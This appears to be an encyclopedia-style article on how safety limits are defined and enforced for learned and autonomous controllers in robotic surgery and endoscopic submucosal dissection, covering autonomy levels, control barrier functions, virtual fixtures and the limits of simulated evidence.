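# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in robotic surgery and endoscopy

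## What learned surgical controllers do and what a safety guarantee means

A learned surgical controller is a computer program, usually a neural network, that turns what a surgical robot senses into motion commands. Engineers train this program, also called a policy, on recordings of surgeons or let it practise by trial and error, mostly in simulation, rather than writing its rules by hand. Research groups have trained policies to pass a needle through tissue, hold tissue taut for a cut and steer an endoscope through the colon. A robot doing any of this can injure a patient in a fraction of a second, so researchers study how to keep these controllers within safe limits, or at least how to measure how often they leave them. Researchers use "safe" for several different things, from a mathematical proof to a regulator's judgement, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

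### Surgical robots and flexible endoscopes

Nearly all robotic surgery today is teleoperation. A surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and motors repeat the movements with thin instruments inside the patient. The computer may scale the movements down or filter out tremor, but the surgeon decides where the instruments go. The da Vinci system, which the American company Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000, established this design. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio et al., 2021) calls it transparent teleoperation and credits it with winning regulatory approval for surgical robots so far. It also allowed Intuitive to argue that the surgeon is entirely responsible unless the machine itself fails. Of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016, only two reached trial. A controller that chooses its own movements undermines Intuitive's argument, because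 the surgeon no longer directs every movement.

A flexible endoscope is a long steerable tube with a camera and a lamp at its tip and a narrow channel for tools. The endoscopist pushes and twists the shaft from outside the body and turns wheels that pull on wires to bend the tip. In the colon, the shaft tends to form loops. Pushing it in five centimetres may then move the tip much less than that and stretch the bowel wall instead. Robotic endoscopes use motors or magnets instead of the endoscopist's hands, but the tip's movement still may not match the command. This mismatch matters for safety proofs because most of them begin with an equation for how the robot moves.

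Much of the laboratory work on rigid instruments uses the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci built largely from retired clinical hardware, with open electronics and software. Researchers can read its joint positions and send it their own commands, which a hospital system does not allow. The kit also exposes controllers to realistic mechanical faults, because the thin cables that drive its instruments stretch and rub, and the tip can be millimetres away from the position calculated from the motor readings. Results on the kit come from tests on phantoms, removed tissue or animals rather than patients.

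### How a controller learns

In imitation learning, the network copies an expert. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, trained controllers on expert demonstrations of needle insertion and tested them in a suturing simulator. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, fits a function â = f(o), where o is the observation, such as a camera image, and â is the predicted action. Training adjusts the network until â is close to the expert's action in the same situation.

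Experts perform the same task differently, however. If half of them steer a needle to the left of a vessel and half to the right, a network that predicts the average steers it into the vessel. Empleo and colleagues used diffusion policies, which avoid this by starting from a random motion and refining it over many small steps into one that resembles a demonstration, so the result follows one route or the other. The training includes no measure of harm. The controller avoids vessels only because the surgeons in the recordings did, so there is no particular reason to expect it to avoid them in a scene unlike any recording (an out-of-distribution scene).

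In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from a score rather than from an expert. Qian and Ren (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*, describe a robot that holds an ultrasound probe and looks for the standard view of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. At each step the robot takes in an image and moves the probe, gaining reward if the move brought the probe closer to the right view and losing reward if not. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning for surgical cutting. Soft tissue cuts cleanly only under tension, so one gripper pinches and pulls the tissue while a second tool cuts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find how the gripper should pull for cutting lines of different shapes.

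Formally, training searches for the policy π that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and E stands for the average over many runs. That average has consequences. Suppose a designer awards 10 points for a completed cut and deducts 100 for a hole in the bowel. Controller A completes 99 cuts in 100 and makes one hole, for an average of 8.9. Controller B never makes a hole but gives up on 20 cuts in 100, for an average of 8.0. Training prefers A. A deduction of 1,000 reverses the order, but a controller that makes holes rarely enough will still beat B. However large the penalty, it remains a price and never becomes a prohibition.

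### Levels of autonomy and the position in late 2026

The usual measure of how much a surgical robot does by itself comes from *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues, who adapted the idea from self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | Example or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's command | Teleoperation, with or without motion scaling |
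| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the movement while the human keeps continuous control | Virtual fixtures, such as a software wall around a vessel |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task that the human starts | The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go; the robot sews |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies, of which the human selects or approves one | A robot that then works without close oversight |
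| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | None exists |

A safety feature can raise a robot's level of autonomy. Adding a no-go zone, a region that the instrument must not enter, moves a teleoperated arm from Level 0 to Level 1, although the surgeon still does all the steering.

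Published autonomy ratings for hospital robots differ partly because they use different scales. Attanasio and colleagues placed commercial platforms "solidly" at Level 0. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) rated 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), putting 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Their scale has no Level 0, so teleoperated systems are rated Level 1. At higher levels, authors also disagree on substance. Lee and colleagues rate a robot that mills bone for a joint replacement at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) calls bone milling a Level 4 action.

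For a safety argument, the autonomy level matters less than how the robot determines its motion. The milling robot follows a plan that a surgeon has checked, on bone that keeps its shape. Attanasio and colleagues would call much of this behaviour automatic, meaning that it is predictable and can absorb only small changes. Autonomous behaviour, by contrast, replans when conditions change a great deal. A learned controller on soft tissue has to handle large changes and lacks that predictability. Lee and colleagues add that risk ultimately depends on the procedure, which no scale of autonomy captures.

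Hospital robots have so far used machine learning mainly for supporting tasks. Only two of the 49 systems had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with aligning the robot to the patient, moving the camera and taking measurements. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA official, describes a newer example, Moon Surgical's Maestro system, which recognises instruments in the video and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre. The camera does not cut tissue, though aiming it badly can still cause harm.

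Learned controllers still cut and sew soft tissue only in the laboratory. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, cites a May 2026 review that found advanced demonstrations only on organs removed from the body (ex vivo) and in animals. In the best known demonstration, Johns Hopkins University's SRT-H system completed a 17-task portion of gallbladder removal on eight ex vivo gallbladders. Most research targets simpler, single tasks such as grasping a needle or tying a knot, which Empleo and colleagues place at Levels 1 to 3.

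News reports can easily make surgical robots seem more autonomous than they are. In July 2026, two humanoid robots operated on pigs, which ABC News covered as a first in *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Human surgeons were steering the robots remotely, as Curl (2026) made clear in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, so the robots were at Level 0. In telesurgery, the surgeon often sits hundreds of miles from the patient, according to Kelly (2026) in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* Telesurgery is also Level 0, because the surgeon still controls the robot.

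### Endoscopic submucosal dissection

Endoscopic submucosal dissection (ESD) presents most of the difficulties in a single operation. It removes an early tumour of the oesophagus, stomach or bowel in one piece, using tools passed through a flexible endoscope. These tumours begin in the mucosa, the inner lining of the digestive tract. The submucosa, a loose layer full of blood vessels, lies between the mucosa and a layer of muscle. The endoscopist has to remove the tumour with some of the submucosa and leave the muscle intact.

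The endoscopist first uses the tip of an electric knife to burn a ring of small dots a few millimetres outside the tumour's edge, because the edge will be hard to see once the tissue swells or bleeds. The endoscopist then injects fluid, often with a blue dye, into the submucosa to lift the tumour away from the muscle. The fluid drains away, so the endoscopist tops it up during the operation. The next step is to cut through the mucosa outside the dots. Many endoscopists open only part of the circle at this stage, since a complete cut lets the fluid escape. In dissection, the last and longest step, the endoscopist moves the knife underneath the tumour, parallel to the muscle, and cuts the fibres of the submucosa until the tumour comes free. Removing the tumour in one piece lets a pathologist check whether the cancer reached the edge of the specimen and how deep it had grown.

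Bleeding and perforation are the two main injuries. Bleeding starts when the knife opens a vessel in the submucosa. The blood covers the lens, hiding the cutting plane from a person or controller that works from the camera image. Some patients bleed only days later. A perforation is a hole through the full thickness of the wall. The knife or its heat can quickly make one where the wall is thin, as it is in the colon, and the contents of the bowel can then leak into the abdomen. Endoscopists close many perforations with clips, but some patients need emergency surgery.

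Avoiding perforation translates naturally into a constraint, a condition that the robot must not break, which is that the knife tip must stay at least a set number of millimetres from the muscle. That distance is hard to measure because uncut tissue hides the muscle from the camera. A large margin doesn't solve the problem, since the submucosa is thin and a cut that stays too shallow runs into the tumour. Bleeding is harder to express as a constraint, because no one can draw a no-go zone around a vessel that nobody has seen yet.

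### Four meanings of "safe"

If a laboratory builds a robot for the dissection step and says it is safe, that claim could rest on any of four kinds of support.

One kind of guarantee is a proof about a model of the robot. The engineer writes equations for how the knife moves and defines the safe set, which contains all the states in which every constraint holds. The proof shows that a knife that starts in the safe set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. The usual tools are control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set. The guarantee covers every moment and every path, including untested ones, provided that the equations describe the real robot and the computer's estimate of the muscle layer is right. Empleo and colleagues, who use control barrier functions, note that standard versions depend heavily on the accuracy of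 the model.

Formal verification is a computer search that takes a trained network and a range of inputs, and either proves that a property of the network's outputs holds for every input in the range or finds an input that breaks it. For example, it might prove that the network never commands movement towards the muscle when the measured distance to it is below one millimetre. The proof covers what the network computes, but not whether the measured distance was correct or whether the arm did what the network commanded. Networks that take camera images are harder to verify because the range of inputs must be described exactly, and nobody has an exact description of "all pictures of a bleeding colon".

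Trials measure a failure rate. For example, a robot might dissect fifty pieces of pig stomach and perforate two. The rate reflects everything that affected the trials, including faults that a model leaves out, such as stretched cables and a smeared lens. But it describes only those fifty pieces, on that bench, with those operators.

The fourth meaning, which regulators use, is an acceptable balance of benefit and risk for patients. In the slides, Agler asks developers to reduce the new risks of autonomy "to an acceptable level", which is not zero. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the announcement of a public workshop on 2 and 3 December, also refers to evaluating benefits and risks. Acceptability depends on the alternative, so a patient might reasonably accept some chance of perforation from ESD if the other choice is to lose a section of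 bowel. The judgement also covers risks in how people and the machine work together, which a proof about the distance between knife and muscle does not address. Agler's list includes clinicians who defer to the machine when it is wrong, users who lose track of what the device is doing, and errors that the machine carries out before anyone can interrupt it.

None of the four implies another. A robot with a correct proof may still cause a perforation because its estimate of the muscle layer was wrong. A robot may also do patients more good than harm without any proof.

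### Why a success rate does not bound the worst case

Developers most often report a success rate, but a short run of successes is weak evidence against serious failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. SRT-H succeeded in eight out of eight trials, so its failure rate could be as high as about 31%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000.

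The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble the trial cases, and they may not. Qian and Ren cite an ultrasound robot that found the correct view of the spine in 92% of attempts when tested on the same patients, but in 46% when tested on different ones. An average can hide such a gap within a single study. For example, a robot might perform 100 dissections, ten of them in scarred tissue where the fluid cushion fails to lift the tumour. If it fails in five of those ten and nowhere else, its overall success rate is 95%, but its success rate in scarred tissue is 50%.

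A success rate also doesn't show how severe the failures were. A robot that stops and calls the surgeon in one case out of twenty has the same success rate as one that perforates the bowel equally often. More trials would narrow the estimate for either robot, but they would not rule out a perforation in the next patient. Ruling it out requires a proof that covers every state in a defined set, and the proof holds only within that set. For example, a proven margin of one millimetre does not protect the patient if the robot has misjudged the position of the muscle by two millimetres.

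## Writing surgical hazards as limits and enforcing them on every command

A proof that a robot never leaves its safe set is only as useful as the definition of that set. A computer cannot act on the instruction "do not injure the patient", so engineers replace it with conditions on quantities that the robot can measure or estimate, such as a distance, a force or a position in the camera image. They write each condition as a function h of the robot's state, which is positive while the condition holds, zero at the limit and negative when the condition is violated. The safe set consists of the states in which no h is negative. A safety filter, a layer of software between the controller and the motors, evaluates every h many times a second and alters any command that would make any h negative.

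### Turning hazards into inequalities

| Hazard | Condition | What the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The tip cuts a vessel or nerve | The distance from the tip to the structure stays above a margin | Where the tip and the structure are |
| The shaft strains the abdominal wall | The shaft passes through a fixed point at the skin | Where that point is, including as the patient breathes |
| The instrument presses too hard | The contact force stays below a cap | The force and the stiffness of the tissue |
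| The instrument moves too fast for anyone to intervene | The speed stays below a cap | The speed of the joints or the tip |
| The instrument works out of sight | Its image stays inside the camera frame | Where the camera points and how far away the instrument is |

The simplest no-go zone is a sphere. If its centre is c and its radius is r, then h = |x − c|² − r² is positive whenever the tip x is outside. *SSP* (2026), which uses such zones to constrain a learned policy, also uses cylinders, which suit vessels. The tip is clear of a cylinder if it is outside the curved side or beyond either end. Each of these two conditions has its own function, and h is the larger of the two because only one condition has to be true. When there are several zones, all their conditions must hold at once.

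Most of an instrument is shaft, which the camera often can't see. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot* (Lykkegaard and Jakobsen, 2015) describes an early test of barrier functions on a real da Vinci robot. As the paper acknowledges, they constrained only the position of the tip, so the rest of the tool could still pass through the forbidden region. In *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities*, Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018) treated each shaft as a line. They steered two 3 mm tools through the nostrils of a model head towards the dura mater, the membrane around the brain, while keeping each shaft within a set distance of three points, at the nostril, at the far end of the sinus and on the membrane. This confined each straight tool to a corridor, so the robot needed no detailed map of the anatomy. Further conditions kept the shafts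 apart and stopped the bulky parts outside the head from colliding.

In keyhole surgery on the abdomen, each instrument enters through a trocar, a tube in a small cut. The shaft can move in four ways: tilting in two directions, rotating about its own axis and sliding in or out. Pushing it sideways at the entry point strains the abdominal wall, so it has to pivot about a fixed point there, which engineers call the remote centre of motion. The da Vinci's arms keep this point fixed mechanically, while a general-purpose arm needs software to do so. The controller in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) applies the constraint to velocities. To move the tip left, the robot swings the outer end of the shaft right, about the entry point.

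A perfect pivot is defined by an equation that no real arm satisfies exactly. *Actuation and Control of Passive Tendon-Driven Soft Extensions Through Rigid Manipulator Motion* (2026) therefore allows tolerances for a rigid arm that carries a soft extension through an opening. It limits where the tool crosses the opening, how far it tilts and how deep it goes, and the robot enforces these limits together with its clearance from obstacles. Breathing also moves the opening. Li, Sadeghian and colleagues (2025), in *RCM Constraint-Consistent Dynamic Control in Surgical Robots*, wrote the pivot as a condition that changes over time and enforced it through the motor torques. In their tests, which included a moving trocar and a person interacting with the arm, the shaft strayed less from the entry point than it did under the methods they compared.

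Speed caps are the easiest to enforce because they apply directly to the command. For a force cap, h = F_max − F, where F is the measured contact force. *Guarding Force* (2024) develops a barrier function of this kind. For visibility, h can be the distance in pixels from the instrument's image to the edge of the frame. *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (2025) builds visibility limits into an autonomous surgery controller that plans ahead under uncertainty.

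### Virtual fixtures

Surgical robots had software limits long before anyone trained a policy to control them. A virtual fixture is a force or position signal that software adds to an operator's movements. *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) distinguishes guidance fixtures, which help the operator follow a path, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep the instrument out of part of the workspace.

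Many forbidden-region fixtures imitate a spring. Once the instrument crosses the boundary, the motors push back with a force proportional to how far it has gone in, so they don't resist until it is already inside. If the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre and the surgeon pushes with 3 newtons, the instrument comes to rest 3 mm inside the forbidden region. A stiffer spring would reduce the intrusion, but high stiffness can make robots with light, easily moved arms unstable. Abbott and colleagues describe stability and effectiveness as conflicting goals for these fixtures.

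On slow, stiff robots that move only at a commanded speed, the software can delete the part of the command that points into the forbidden region, but flexible joints and momentum may still carry the tip across the boundary. Abbott and colleagues reproduced this by mounting the tool on a spring on a single-axis device and asking eight people to push against a virtual wall. The tool stopped crossing the wall when the software adjusted the wall's position to allow for the robot's momentum and the dynamics of the user's hand. A faster robot has to start slowing down farther from the boundary, and barrier functions build this dependence on speed into the limit.

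A fixture that pushes on the surgeon's hand relies partly on the surgeon to respond. When a learned controller issues the commands, no hand is there to receive that force, so the limit has to act on the commands themselves.

In *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (2025), Kim, Iturrate and colleagues criticise virtual fixtures for typically switching limits on abruptly, which causes jerk that can damage tissue, and for lacking formal safety guarantees. Both criticisms apply to the spring wall. Earlier optimisation-based methods also often activated a limit only when the robot reached the boundary, which Marinho and colleagues say can cause peaks in acceleration. In a comparison in *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019), a tool under one of these methods strayed 5.27 mm from the plane it was supposed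 to follow.

But Kim and colleagues' criticism is too broad. Marinho and colleagues call their limits virtual fixtures, yet those limits take effect gradually and satisfy the same inequality that gives barrier functions their guarantee. The important differences between methods are in the inequality they enforce and what they assume about the robot.

### The barrier condition and the nearest safe velocity

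Suppose that a robot must keep its knife outside a sphere of radius r around a lesion. Let D be the distance from the tip to the centre, so that h = D − r is the remaining gap. Forbidding motion towards the lesion everywhere would be safe but useless, while forbidding it only at h = 0 would require the robot to stop instantly. A control barrier function (CBF) allows an approach speed that shrinks with the gap:

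dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α, in units of "per second", sets how fast the robot may close a given gap. If the robot always approaches as fast as the condition allows, then dh/dt = −αh, and the solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). The gap shrinks by the same fraction each second and never reaches zero. Any other motion that satisfies the condition leaves a gap at least as large at every moment. A tip that starts outside the sphere therefore stays outside, a property called forward invariance, and the proof doesn't depend on where the command came from.

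To apply this to a command, let n be the arrow of length 1 that points from the centre of the lesion to the tip. The gap changes at the rate n·v, the part of the velocity v that points away from the lesion. The filter receives the nominal velocity v₀ and looks for the velocity v that

minimises |v − v₀|² subject to n·v ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, meaning a problem with a squared cost and linear limits, and computers solve small ones in milliseconds. With a single limit, the answer fits on one line. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, give it as

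v = v₀ + max(−n·v₀ − αh, 0)·n.

The filter adds just enough outward velocity to meet the limit, and adds nothing if the command already meets it.

For example, suppose the boundary is 5 mm from the centre of the lesion and the tip is 7 mm from the centre, which leaves a gap of 2 mm. The controller commands 4 mm/s inward and 3 mm/s sideways. With α = 0.4 per second, the maximum inward speed is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 mm/s. The filter cuts the inward speed from 4 to 0.8 mm/s and keeps the sideways speed at 3 mm/s, so the knife moves around the lesion while slowly getting closer. With α = 2 per second, the maximum inward speed is 2 × 2 = 4 mm/s, which equals the commanded speed, so the filter changes nothing. If the gap were any smaller, the filter would reduce the inward speed, for instance to 3 mm/s at a gap of 1.5 mm.

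Both settings keep the knife outside the boundary in theory. But if the controller keeps asking for fast inward motion, the gap takes almost six seconds to shrink from 2 mm to 0.2 mm with α = 0.4, and just over one second with α = 2. The lower setting wastes time and may prevent the knife from reaching tissue it needs to cut close to the boundary. The higher setting leaves less time to detect an error.

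Marinho and colleagues tested the same inequality on an industrial arm holding a surgical-sized tool. They commanded the tip to move 45 mm downwards and placed a forbidden plane 25 mm below its starting point. Without the limit, the tip went through the plane. With the limit, it never crossed the plane in five runs, each with a different value of α between 0 and 16 per second. At α = 0, it could not move towards the plane at all. The tip moved through free air, which favours their method's assumption that the arm follows its velocity commands closely.

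If the forbidden region moves, the rate at which the gap changes also depends on the region's velocity. Marinho and colleagues simulated two tools whose paths crossed. When the first tool ignored the second, and the second responded only to the first one's position, they collided. They stayed apart when the second tool also accounted for the first one's velocity. When both tools responded to position alone, they also avoided each other, but they slowed down unnecessarily when the other tool was already moving away.

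The filter can handle many limits by adding one constraint to the quadratic program for each. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a robot arm enforced 168 at once while updating its commands more than 1,000 times a second. With fixed no-go zones and a robot that follows velocity commands perfectly, the program always has a solution if the tip starts in the safe set, because standing still satisfies every constraint. Standing still can still cause harm, though, because an electric knife that stops with its current on keeps heating the tissue it touches.

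Applying the same algebra to force also requires the tissue's stiffness. If tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness k, pressing into it at speed s raises the force at the rate k·s, so the condition becomes s ≤ α(F_max − F)/k. With a cap of 1 newton, a present force of 0.6 newtons, a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre and α = 2, the robot may press inward at up to 4 mm/s. If the tissue is scarred and four times as stiff as assumed, the force rises four times as fast at that speed. The robot then behaves as though α were 8, and any safety margin that depends on a modest α is lost.

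### Holding a command between updates

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the velocity continuously. A real filter computes a command, holds it for a time step dt and then computes the next. If the knife heads straight for the lesion at the highest permitted speed, αh, it covers a distance of αh·dt during the step. The new gap is

h_new = h − αh·dt = (1 − α·dt)h.

If α·dt is below 1, the gap stays positive. At 1 the knife reaches the boundary, and above 1 it crosses, even though every command satisfied the barrier condition when the filter issued it. In the example with α = 2 and a gap of 2 mm, holding the inward speed of 4 mm/s for 0.6 seconds moves the knife 2.4 mm, which is 0.4 mm past the boundary.

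Motor controllers normally run far faster than that. Marinho and colleagues updated commands every 8 milliseconds, so even with α = 16 the product was only about 0.13. The danger comes from slower parts of the system. If the robot gets the size of the gap from image processing that delivers two results a second, and cannot update it between results, α = 2 already brings the product to 1. A stalled computer or frozen video feed has the same effect, so the filter needs a rule for stopping the robot when its information is too old.

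Keeping α·dt below 1 is necessary but does not ensure smooth motion. Lykkegaard and Jakobsen surrounded a forbidden ellipsoid with a rim 1 cm thick, in which a safety controller gradually took over. In simulation, the da Vinci arm moved smoothly around the ellipsoid. On the real robot, a slow network connection limited the filter to 100 updates a second, and the arm moved erratically. Lykkegaard and Jakobsen blamed the update rate and expected 2,000 updates a second to fix the problem, but they also cited inaccurate geometry and a poor method of calculating joint angles.

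### When the robot lags behind its command

A robot has mass, so it cannot change velocity instantly. A torque command affects the acceleration of the gap rather than its speed, so the filter has to begin braking earlier. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation* uses a first-order condition for velocity commands and a second-order one for torques. The method in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also needs the second-order form for contact forces. Second-order conditions normally require equations for the robot's inertia, friction and gravity, which are hard to obtain for a flexible endoscope.

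Molnar and colleagues avoid those equations with a method they call model-free safety-critical control. The filter uses only geometry to compute a safe velocity, as in the example above, and an existing velocity controller makes the robot follow it. The main assumption is that the tracking error, which is the gap between the actual and the safe velocity, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), where λ measures how quickly the controller responds. They prove that the robot stays in the safe set if it corrects its velocity faster than it may approach the boundary (λ > α) and starts far enough from the boundary given its initial tracking error. The proof doesn't cover a tip that is already close to a lesion and moving quickly toward it.

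The first example in Molnar and colleagues also shows how strict this assumption is. They simulated a point mass avoiding obstacles with the simplest velocity controller, which pushes in proportion to the tracking error. Its gain corresponds to λ = 1 per second. The mass kept clear with α = 0.1 and 0.2 but crossed the boundary with α = 0.5 and 1. It crossed at α = 0.5 even though α was less than λ, which might seem enough for the theorem to guarantee safety.

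A short calculation explains the result. On a head-on approach the safe velocity is −αh, and the controller accelerates the mass in proportion to the difference from it. The gap then follows

h″ + λh′ + αλh = 0,

the equation of a damped spring. Such a spring swings past zero unless λ is at least 4α, which here means that α must not exceed 0.25. With α = 0.5, a mass that is 2 units from the boundary and approaching at 1 unit per second crosses it by about 0.13 units. The theorem does not cover this case because the safe velocity keeps changing as the mass moves, and the simple controller is always slightly behind. Its error does not die away as the theorem requires. Molnar and colleagues prove the strict property for a controller that includes the robot's full equations of motion, which reintroduces the model. For the simple controller they prove something weaker.

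The weaker result is called input-to-state safety. It treats the controller's tracking error as a bounded disturbance and guarantees that the robot stays inside an enlarged safe set. If the tip's actual velocity towards the lesion never exceeds the permitted value by more than δ, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ, and the gap cannot fall below −δ/α. With δ = 0.2 mm/s, the knife may intrude by up to 0.5 mm if α = 0.4, or up to 0.1 mm if α = 2. A smaller α helps a slow robot keep up but lets a steady error carry it further across the boundary.

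An engineer who knows δ can compensate by enlarging the no-go zone, but if δ is unknown, the guarantee's margin is unknown too. An extra half millimetre matters little around the outside of a lesion but a great deal in the thin submucosa underneath.

Molnar and colleagues tested a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot. The drone and the four-legged robot had the obstacles' locations, and both avoided the obstacles with α = 0.2. None of the three robots touches anything resembling tissue. The theorem doesn't depend on the type of robot, but measurements are needed to determine whether a given surgical robot satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

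That measurement is difficult because manufacturers rarely publish λ. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025), Shen, Kim and Sloth estimate it from recordings of the robot's motion. They train a neural network to find a function that shrinks as the tracking error dies away, then derive the fastest rate that the recordings support. Some recordings may violate this rate, so they bound how often that happens and derive a condition that holds with a stated probability. They tested the method on a UR5e industrial arm. It replaces a guess about λ with evidence, but the guarantee is now partly statistical and covers only motions like the recorded ones. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) extends the model-free theory to systems that respond to commands with longer chains of delay.

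### A simulated cut around early tumours

Kim and colleagues applied this method to the marking and cutting steps of ESD, but not to injection or dissection. They aimed to keep the knife from damaging the tumour or a second one nearby.

Their program places a spherical boundary around each tumour, with a radius that includes a margin for the cut. It then joins a ring of marking points with straight lines to form the knife's path. At each moment, the nominal command is the velocity that would follow this path. The quadratic program finds the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition for every sphere. A simple velocity controller then carries it out, pushing in proportion to the tracking error.

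The researchers tested the program in MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work, on a model of a small arm with three joints. One joint slides in and out and two rotate, and the arm is 3.7 mm thick. To give the filter something to do, they deliberately put some marking points in the wrong place:

- In the first scenario, a single tumour had two marks inside its boundary.
- The second scenario had two tumours close together, with one mark inside the boundary of the tumour that the robot was supposed to leave alone.
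- In the third, again with two tumours, two unsafe marks lay inside the boundary of the tumour that the robot was to remove.

A robot following the planned path without a filter would have crossed the boundary in all three scenarios. The filter made the knife leave the path near the unsafe marks and move along the outside of the sphere, keeping h at or above zero each time. Kim and colleagues also varied α and found that higher values let the knife follow the planned path more closely and come nearer to the boundary. They warn that a very large α could break the guarantee. The arm tracked the safe velocity closely in the results they show for α = 0.4.

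The simulations show that the filter can correct a faulty path when everything else is right. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an operation, because Kim and colleagues supply the position and size of each tumour in advance, whereas a real system would have to estimate them from the endoscope's images. The same images would probably determine both the marks and the spheres, so an error in locating the tissue could move both together, and the filter would keep the knife away from the wrong place.

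They also claim a stronger formal guarantee than the mathematics supports. They state that the original safe set is forward invariant and cite Molnar and colleagues' result on disturbances, but that result covers only the enlarged set. Their simple velocity controller always lags a little behind a changing command, so the strict theorem does not apply either. The simulated knife stayed outside the original boundary in three scenarios, but this does not prove that it always will. They also chose λ by hand.

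The simulation omits tissue contact. A knife drags on the tissue it cuts, and the tissue pulls back, changes shape and then suddenly gives way. Kim and colleagues argue that their method is robust to these forces because it can treat them as a disturbance. This is correct for the enlarged set, but they do not estimate how large the forces are, so the enlargement could be a tenth of a millimetre or several millimetres.

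The arm's cables may be an even greater problem. Motors outside the patient move an endoscopic robot's joints by pulling long, thin cables through a curved tube. Like those of the da Vinci Research Kit, the cables stretch and rub, so the tip's position depends on previous movements as well as on the motors' current positions, an effect called hysteresis. When the motors reverse, they first have to take up slack and overcome friction, so the tip briefly stands still or keeps drifting in its old direction. The joints are too small for position sensors, so the computer has to estimate the tip's velocity from the motors. The estimate may show the knife retreating from the tumour before the knife has begun to move, in which case the velocity controller detects no error and makes no correction.

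Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a mathematical model of hysteresis, such as the Bouc–Wen model, which accounts for the effect of past movements. They expect results similar to those in simulation once the estimate is good enough, but they have not tested this. Adding the model would also weaken the method's main attraction, which was that it avoided modelling the robot. The filter would again depend on a model, though only of the cables and not of the whole arm.

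The spheres also do not prevent perforation, the injury that endoscopists fear most in this operation. They keep the knife away from the tumours but do not limit how deep it cuts, so it could stay outside every sphere and still go through the bowel wall. Preventing this requires a separate limit on the knife's distance to the hidden muscle. The same spheres would also not work for the dissection step. Early tumours are flat and the colon wall is only a few millimetres thick, so a sphere with a radius of 5 mm would extend through the submucosa into the muscle and forbid the cut that frees the tumour.

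The spheres also do not stop the knife from cutting too far out. Kim and colleagues say their method preserves the normal lining around and between tumours, but it treats any position outside the spheres as safe. Unless the designer adds an outer boundary, how much healthy tissue the robot spares depends on the planned path.

Finally, no part of the controller is learned. The knife follows a path that a short program draws through the marking points. The barrier condition would work the same way for a learned policy, and Empleo and colleagues use the same filter with an ellipsoid to stop a learned suturing controller from pulling the needle hard enough to tear tissue. But a planned path with a few misplaced marks is a limited test of the filter. A policy that reacts to each new image can change its command abruptly and push against the boundary for minutes at a time, and Kim and colleagues'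 three scenarios test neither behavior.

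## Keeping the limits in the right place when tissue moves

During an operation, a computer has to estimate where each boundary lies, a step that Kim and colleagues' simulation left out. If the computer places a tumour's boundary 3 mm too far to the left, the knife can cut 3 mm into the right side of the tumour without violating any barrier condition.

### From an image to a boundary

The computer usually needs three steps to locate a boundary. Segmentation labels each pixel as tumour, healthy tissue or instrument. Depth estimation gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Calibration then converts the resulting 3D points from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. An error in any step puts the boundary in the wrong place.

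Early tumours are hard to segment because they are flat and look much like the tissue around them. Japanese endoscopists routinely spray a blue dye on the stomach to bring out a tumour's edge, but Su, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Gastric Cancer* that the resulting outline is still inaccurate in about 20% of patients with early gastric cancer. They also describe a network whose outlines reached the required overlap of at least 0.80 with the reference in 83% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of cancer.

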